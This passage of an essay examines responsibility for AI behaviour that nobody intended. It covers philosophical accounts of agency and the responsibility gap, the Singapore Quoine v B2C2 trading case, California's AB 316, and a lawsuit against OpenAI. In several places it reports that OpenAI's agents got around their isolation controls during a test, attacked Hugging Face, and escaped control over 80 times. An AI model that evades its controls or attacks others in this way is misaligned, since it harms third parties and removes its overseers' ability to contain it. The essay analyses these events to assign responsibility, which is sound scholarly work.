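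In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the least demanding version of the extension view, which is also the version that best fits the evidence. They see AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. They don't think this requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and rely instead on familiar methods such as monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes. They also doubt that a system that takes its orders disastrously literally would ever be given much power, because it would first have to prove reliable in less important work and would fail to do so.

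Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that somebody intended everything an AI system does, so the hostile answers and the naming conventions don't contradict their view. Some of the evidence supports it. Naming a safety lead is an ordinary management technique, and the attack on Hugging Face subsided when the agents' runs ended. But the agents got around the controls OpenAI had in place to isolate them. They did so during a test, and testing is supposed to expose unreliable systems before they can hurt anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the controls were poor and that OpenAI should have given the agents fewer permissions. That is probably true, but it means that people have to achieve control each time and can't assume they have it because AI is a tool.

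In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that human and organisational change will determine how fast it affects society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

OpenAI's two groups of agents fit that description fairly well. A computer could check the proof line by line, but nobody has a program that checks whether ten thousand agents are behaving acceptably. The three authors also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and ask for institutional reform. Resilience matters mainly if some systems will do things that the people in charge of them tried to prevent.

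## Responsibility for behaviour nobody intended

When a computing system does something its makers tried to prevent, somebody may still have to answer for it. People are often held responsible for things they never intended, such as a fire they started through carelessness. It is therefore not safe to infer that makers are responsible because a system extends their intentions, or that nobody is responsible because its behaviour is beyond anyone's design.

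### Moral entities and moral agents

A moral agent is someone who can act rightly or wrongly and deserve praise or blame for it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers can never be moral agents, although they are "moral entities" that ethics should not ignore. She starts from a standard account of action, in which an agent's mental states, including an intention to act, cause outward behaviour that affects somebody who can be harmed or helped. Johnson grants that a computer's internal states cause outward events that can hurt people, such as switching off a life-support machine. But she thinks computers have no mental states, and that even if they did, they would have no intentions that arise from freedom.

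To show what she means by freedom, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not, because only John forms the intention to act. Some people reply that neural networks are also free in a sense, since their behaviour isn't fully determined. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether they are undetermined in the same morally relevant way as people. That may be true, but it supports suspending judgement rather than concluding that computers can never be moral agents.

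Johnson's positive claim does not depend on this argument. She says that artefacts have "intentionality", meaning that their designers have made them ready to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. This is neither Searle's aboutness nor an intention in the ordinary sense. A search engine's programmers, for example, make it ready to turn any words a user types into a list of results, without specifying every list. The result depends on the designer, the artefact and the user, and Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover all three.

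Johnson gives the example of a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the mine's designers nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns the best method for each kind of machine. In time, its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, which Johnson says just means that they are "engaging in risky behavior".

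The landmine shows that people can be responsible for a death that nobody intended. Johnson's account of responsibility therefore needs only a much weaker claim than the extension view, namely that people deliberately built the device and put it where it was. The worm is a less useful test because its user meant to do harm from the start. Her account is also harder to apply to a system with many makers, because each can blame the others.

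Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, do without mental states altogether. Whether something is an agent depends, for them, on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that somebody chooses to observe. At a given level, an agent has three properties:

- **Interactivity:** it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
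- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A routing program that retrains itself every night might count as adaptable to one observer but not to another. A dispatcher who sees only orders and routes would notice that it responds to new orders, revises plans when no order has come in, and gradually changes how it chooses streets. An engineer who can see the retraining procedure might say that the program is not adaptable at that level, because it has always followed the same rule for adjusting its weights. Turing made a similar point about the unchanging rules of a learning machine.

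Floridi and Sanders set a threshold on what one observes of an agent, and call the agent good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that no van crosses private land, a single trip through a private timber yard makes the routing program evil. "Evil" is a strange word for a routing program, and the standard is harsh for one that plans thousands of harmless trips. But the approach lets people say that a system has done wrong and needs correcting before they have decided whether it has a mind or whom to blame.

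Floridi and Sanders also separate moral agency from responsibility, so their disagreement with Johnson is narrower than it first appears. Johnson denies that a computer can be responsible by itself, and they can call it a moral agent without calling it responsible. She still thinks they have chosen the wrong level of abstraction, because it hides the people who build and use the machine. She fears that people who think of computers as independent agents will be less likely to demand better designs. Her fear is reasonable, since people who run companies sometimes avoid responsibility by attributing their own decisions to the company.

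### The responsibility gap

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether, under Floridi and Sanders' approach, an agent that changes its own programming can become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Andreas Matthias had already argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that makers lose responsibility for what learning machines do, and that nobody else acquires it.

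Matthias begins with ordinary machines. If someone burns down his house with a candle that is working normally, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. By describing what a machine will do, the manufacturer gives the operator control over it, and responsibility goes with the control. His argument about learning machines then runs roughly as follows:

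1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does in that situation.
4. Nobody else has the necessary control either.
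5. So nobody is responsible.

He supports the second premise with the example of a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Such a system also can't avoid making mistakes, because it learns by trial and error while people use it. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

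Matthias requires manufacturers to foresee too much before he holds them responsible. He admits that a manufacturer may know, for example, that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but he dismisses this because it does not guarantee that a given lift will work. Yet a brewery that knows one bottle in ten thousand will burst can decide not to sell the bottles, even though it cannot tell which one will burst. The makers of the robot pet did not need to foresee that it would gallop. They knew the pet would change how it moved in homes with children, and they could have limited its speed. A rule that no call may wait longer than five minutes would have helped the executive and still let the lifts learn.

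People can therefore be responsible for knowingly releasing something they cannot predict. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He considers this a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. But a city's need for a risky machine is a reason to share the costs of accidents, not to excuse a maker who left out an affordable safeguard.

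Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, add that designers choose how much control people will have while a program runs. In one example, a program buys shares in the best available company. If two companies tie, it could ask its user, take the first in alphabetical order, or choose at random. A user who is never asked will find the purchases harder to predict, but only because a designer decided that the program would not ask. Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people involved at every stage of designing and deploying an AI system.

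Another reply is that people can owe compensation without being at fault. In many legal systems, an employer pays for harm that employees do in the course of their work, and the owner of a dangerous animal pays for the injuries it causes. The usual justifications are that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs, and that a business can insure against accidents more easily than a stranger can. If the robot pet's manufacturer were liable on this basis, it would have to pay for the child's injuries even if nobody had predicted the galloping.

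This reply settles who pays, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. If a company has tested its product carefully, limited what it can do and warned its customers, someone may have to pay for an injury even though nobody is to blame for it. That isn't obviously a problem. Matthias himself says that when a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues similarly that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that any gap they do create need not be a problem.

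By 2023 Matthias was more concerned with the power of those who should be held responsible. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

The gap can still cause difficulties where the law depends on what somebody knew or intended. Chiappetta and Mahari warn that developers may lack the required mental state and users may be too far removed from the decision, while the AI system cannot have legal duties. Judges in Singapore faced a version of this problem with a much simpler program.

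### Ten bitcoins for one ether

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided who should bear the cost of thirteen absurd trades between computer programs. B2C2 used a program to trade the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether on Quoine's exchange. The program calculated its prices from the best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written nearly all of it, realised that there might sometimes be too few orders to do this. To keep the program running, he gave it a fallback price for selling ether, which he eventually set at 10 bitcoins per ether.

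In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program to match. The program made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades (those that ensure there is always somebody to buy from or sell to). It could no longer receive prices from elsewhere, and the exchange ran short of orders. On 19 April, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could not cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

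The trades went through at about 10 bitcoins per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for about 309 ether, worth just over 12 bitcoins at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms said a completed order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. But nobody at B2C2 had considered these trades when they took place, so the trial judge looked at what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the program. Four of the five appeal judges also looked to the programmer's knowledge, but they considered the whole period from the writing of the program until the contracts were made, as the law firm WongPartnership explains in *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake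 in algorithmic trading*.

Under the majority's test, the contracts would have been invalid if Boonen had known, or should have known, that no one would accept the price except by mistake, and had set out to exploit this. They would also have been invalid if he had learned of the mistake later and left the program running to profit from it. The majority found that neither was the case. According to Asia Law Network, it also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, but not for breach of trust. The decision is final because the Court of Appeal is Singapore's highest court.

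Jonathan Mance dissented. According to *Algorithmic contracts*, he thought a court could set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong, regardless of when anyone could have noticed the mistake. A human trader offered 250 times the market price would surely have suspected a mistake.

Under the majority's test, a programmer who gives little thought to unusual situations may find it easier to keep an undeserved profit. But Quoine caused the problem and was best placed to prevent it, for example by blocking trades at extreme prices.

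The majority could treat Boonen's knowledge as decisive partly because his program was deterministic and could not develop responses of its own. He had typed in the price himself, although he had not foreseen these trades. If a trained model had generated the price, possibly no programmer would ever have considered it, and the majority's test would be much harder to apply. Mance's test would be easier to apply because it depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed, not on what a programmer had in mind.

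### A barred defence in California

California has dealt with one version of the responsibility gap by statute. Since 1 January 2026, under California Civil Code section 1714.46, people and companies sued over harm involving an AI system they developed, modified or used can't defend themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed this rule in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

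Under the rule, defendants can still dispute that their system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly at fault. Suppose a delivery firm's AI agent sends a van through a timber merchant's yard and the van breaks a gate. The firm cannot excuse itself by saying that the agent chose the route on its own, but it can argue that the gate was already broken or that the merchant had left it swinging into the van's path.

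AB 316 does not automatically make the firm liable either. The California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* (2025) notes that, under existing law, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care as well as those they cause on purpose. The merchant could rely on that rule without having to show that anyone at the firm intended the van to enter the yard.

The law firm Baker Botts connects the statute with IBM's 1979 observation that a computer cannot be held accountable, and concludes that accountability must pass to the people who build, modify or deploy it. This is close to Johnson's position. The conclusion doesn't depend on the AI system having carried out those people's intentions, because the statute bars the defence even if the system really did act autonomously.

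Courts may find it hard to separate the defence that AB 316 bars from the defence that the harm was unforeseeable. A company could argue that its model had learned something in use that no one could have predicted, which restates Matthias's second premise. If judges accept this argument too readily, AB 316 will change very little. They could avoid that by asking whether the company should have foreseen the general kind of harm, rather than the exact sequence of events.

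### California's case against OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. As Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. It accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public rights. The state wants the court to impose civil penalties and order changes to OpenAI's business practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

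The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends partly on how many of those incidents came before it and how similar they were to it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public and obstructed the state's investigation. A court could decide those allegations without a theory of what AI agents are, because they concern what people at the company said and did.

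OpenAI responded that California seems to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it weakens any claim that the attack was unforeseeable. OpenAI's attempt to isolate the agents from one another also weakens that claim, since people do not usually take precautions against risks they have never imagined. OpenAI could still argue that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time, or that this attack was very different from anything it had reason to expect.

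The lawsuit is less than three weeks old, and California has yet to prove its allegations. It is unclear whether AB 316 will affect the outcome, because the law covers harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff here is the state, not Hugging Face. In any case, California does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, and OpenAI could win without showing that its agents had goals of their own.

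Liability therefore remains an open question whichever view of the agents is correct. Someone could believe that nobody designed the attack and that OpenAI should still pay for it because the company ran a dangerous test carelessly. Someone else could believe that the agents were only extending OpenAI's goal of getting passing scores, but the company had taken enough care to owe nothing.
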